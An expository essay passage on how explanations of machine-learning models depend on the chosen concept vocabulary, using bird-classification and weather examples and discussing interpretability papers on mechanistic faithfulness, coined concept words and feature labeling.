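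Pavel Tichý replied to Miller by denying that the two languages say the same thing, rather than by ranking the vocabularies. In ordinary words, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" differ in only one respect, so they are neighbours. In the new words, the corresponding descriptions differ in every respect. If possibilities are partly defined by their neighbours, the two languages cannot be describing the same possibilities. The drawback of this view is that two groups of forecasters could study the same weather and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

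Peter Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex, which means that anything between two examples of a concept is also an example. If we place the four kinds of bird at the corners of a square, with wing colour along one side and tail colour along the other, the black-winged birds lie along an edge and the two-tone birds at opposite corners, so "black wing" is convex and "two-tone" is not. But if "two-tone" and "black tail" form the sides of the square, the black-winged birds are at opposite corners, so we can use convexity to rank concepts only after we have chosen a space.

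A more practical reason to prefer wings and tails is that someone with a paintbrush can change either one without touching the other. To change the tail's colour and keep the bird two-tone, they would have to paint both. It is easier to predict what a change will do when the vocabulary's concepts can be changed separately. This reason depends on how birds are built and doesn't require any property to be perfectly natural.

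The best vocabulary also depends on the model. If a different model sorted birds by whether they were two-tone, an explanation in the second developer's vocabulary would give all the credit to "two-tone", while one in the first developer's vocabulary would split it equally between the wing and the tail.

### What stays the same

The table shows what a reversible change of vocabulary leaves alone and what it can alter.

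| Stays the same | Can change |
|---|---|
| the label the model gives each bird | the credit each concept gets |
| the effect of painting the tail | the effect of changing the tail concept while holding the other concept fixed |
| the share of birds with every concept right | the average accuracy per concept |
| the information all the concepts together carry about the label | the information one concept carries |

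Suppose a bird of species 1 has a black wing and a black tail. If someone paints the tail red, a model that identifies the color of both parts correctly still outputs species 1. This changes one concept in the first vocabulary but two in the other, because the bird is now two-tone. If a user instead changes only the score for "black tail" and leaves "two-tone" at "no", the scores describe a bird that is red all over, and the label switches to species 2. The effect of changing a concept score therefore depends on the list of concepts, unlike the effect of editing the photograph.

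If the extractor can learn any mapping, the choice of vocabulary also doesn't affect the number of ways to misread the concepts and still get every label right. That number, which was 27 for the self-driving car including the intended reading, depends only on which situations share a label.

These facts come closest to an explanation that is the same in every vocabulary, but there are too many to test them all. Describing birds with 112 yes-or-no concepts allows about 5 × 10³³ combinations, and photographs vary in far more ways. Anyone who wants to understand the model has to choose which changes to try and then summarise the results, and both steps require concepts.

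### The concepts a model uses

Two networks can behave identically but arrive at their labels differently. One might have a unit that detects black wings, while the other might combine units for "two-tone" and "black tail". No test of inputs and outputs alone could distinguish them, but an explanation that credits only the wings would be faithful only to the first.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build on this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The field therefore has to assume that there is something inside the model to find. They argue that the network's own computations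 already form an explanation, which researchers can extract.

They also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise well. They argue that the project cannot succeed without it. The principle could hold for only some networks. Even where it holds, matching the activations may not determine which vocabulary is right. If a layer contains two numbers, one researcher can describe them as they are and another can describe their sum and difference. Both descriptions predict the activations perfectly, so the match can't show which one names the concepts the model uses.

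A model's concepts may have no names in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should then invent names for them, starting from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently. In an earlier study, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn at least some of a machine's concepts.

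Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent this word, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. They tried this on Google's language model Gemma, where one new word stood for the human idea of varied answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen number. Its guesses were much more varied when the request included the new word.

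The researchers trained another new word on answers that Gemma had scored high or low for quality. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest, so the new word showed something about how Gemma judges answers.

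One objection to coining new words is that a long description can stand in for any missing word. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible but point out that talking without a word such as "house" would be awkward. They also think new names protect against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. A new name would have reminded them that it might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

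A developer could also give a new name, such as "wing-M", to a "black wing" score that responds to oak leaves. The explanation would no longer be false, since it would not mention black wings. But a birder who reads that wing-M added 2.4 learns nothing until somebody finds out what wing-M responds to. Hewitt and colleagues judge a new word by whether people can do something useful with it, and accept that this does not solve the problem of faithfulness. Gemma's change in behaviour shows that people can use the word to control the model, but not that anyone knows what the word means.

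Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that if one system's concepts meet certain conditions, they can always be worked out, at least approximately, from the concepts of another system that models the same environment. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to put a network's concepts into human terms. But credit can still change in translation, as it does when "two-tone" and "black tail" are translated perfectly into wings and tails.

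### Where theory enters machine learning

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue that building a model that learns directly from data can be fairly independent of the theories of the field in which people will use it. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and the procedure can be the same for birds as for cancer cells. Using and interpreting the model still requires the field's theories. Termine et al. propose separate terms for different degrees of influence, from "theory indifference" through "theory-aid" to "theory-infection".

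Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, rejects the idea that independence comes in degrees. Any inference from known cases to new ones needs both data and assumptions, so no method of learning is free of theory. Researchers make these assumptions when they formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. If they ignore them, they can mistake their own arbitrary choices for discoveries about the world.

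The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they use "theory" differently. Termine and colleagues mean the knowledge of a particular scientific field, whereas Andrews includes any prior way of conceiving the subject. A network can learn to sort photographs into 200 bird species without any ornithology in its training procedure, but somebody had to decide what the species were and which photographs to collect.

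Concept bottleneck models clearly fit Andrews's argument, because people choose the concepts before training. CUB also shows how an assumption can be mistaken for a discovery. An extractor that scores a hidden wing as black has learned the effect of the majority vote, but a developer who forgot about the vote might conclude that the extractor was very good at detecting wings.

### Dependent on a vocabulary but still open to correction

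The case that every explanation depends on a vocabulary is strong. Explanations consist of statements, and statements use concepts. The facts that stay the same in every vocabulary are too numerous to be useful until someone selects and groups them, which takes concepts. How an explanation divides credit among concepts depends on which ones are on the list, even when all of them are right. Anyone who checks an explanation also needs concepts to describe what they find. Paul Churchland made a similar point about observation, and nothing in the bird or weather examples suggests how an explanation could avoid this dependence.

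Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) go further in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They draw on the philosopher Karen Barad's agential realism, which holds that observers, instruments and the things observed do not exist as separate entities before they come together. On this view, an explanation emerges from the model, the tools, the people and the setting together, rather than already existing inside the model. They criticise the belief that a method such as the Shapley value gives the one correct division of credit. The xor example supports this criticism, because the division is unique only for a given list of concepts and a given *v*.

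Some vocabularies are still better than others. A model limited to "black tail" would classify only half the birds correctly, and no inference layer could improve on that. Someone can also find a problem with a vocabulary without having a better one to offer. If two birds have the same true value for every listed concept and the model gives them different labels, those values cannot explain the difference. Either the list is incomplete or the concept scores respond to something other than those concepts.

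People can still find extraction errors even though they decide what "black" means, because that decision doesn't change the colour of any particular wing. Sider makes the same point about cats: if "cat" had meant ostrich, cats would still have had four legs. One birder might count a wing as black if it reflects less than 10% of the light that falls on it, and another might prefer a threshold of 5% or 15%. They would disagree about a few dark brown wings, but if a light meter shows that a summer tanager's wing reflects 30%, they can agree that the extractor was wrong to score it as black.

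The measurement relies on a theory of light and the concept of a wing but not on the extractor, so it meets Peter Kosso's condition that evidence should not depend on the claim under test. A second vision-language model might not meet this condition, since it could make the same mistakes as the extractor. Repainting the wing in a photograph and rerunning the extractor tests what the extractor's score means. This test uses the extractor but doesn't require trusting its score, because it only checks whether the score changes.

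Morreale and colleagues describe a labeling error in earlier work on a language model, where researchers had grouped several internal features under the label "Michael Jordan". Some of these features respond more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Michael Jordan. The paper takes this as evidence that human labels are prone to error. Labels can be wrong only if something about the model makes them right or wrong. People chose the words "Michael Jordan" and used particular tools to examine the features, but anyone who runs the same texts through the model will find that it responds to air conditioners.
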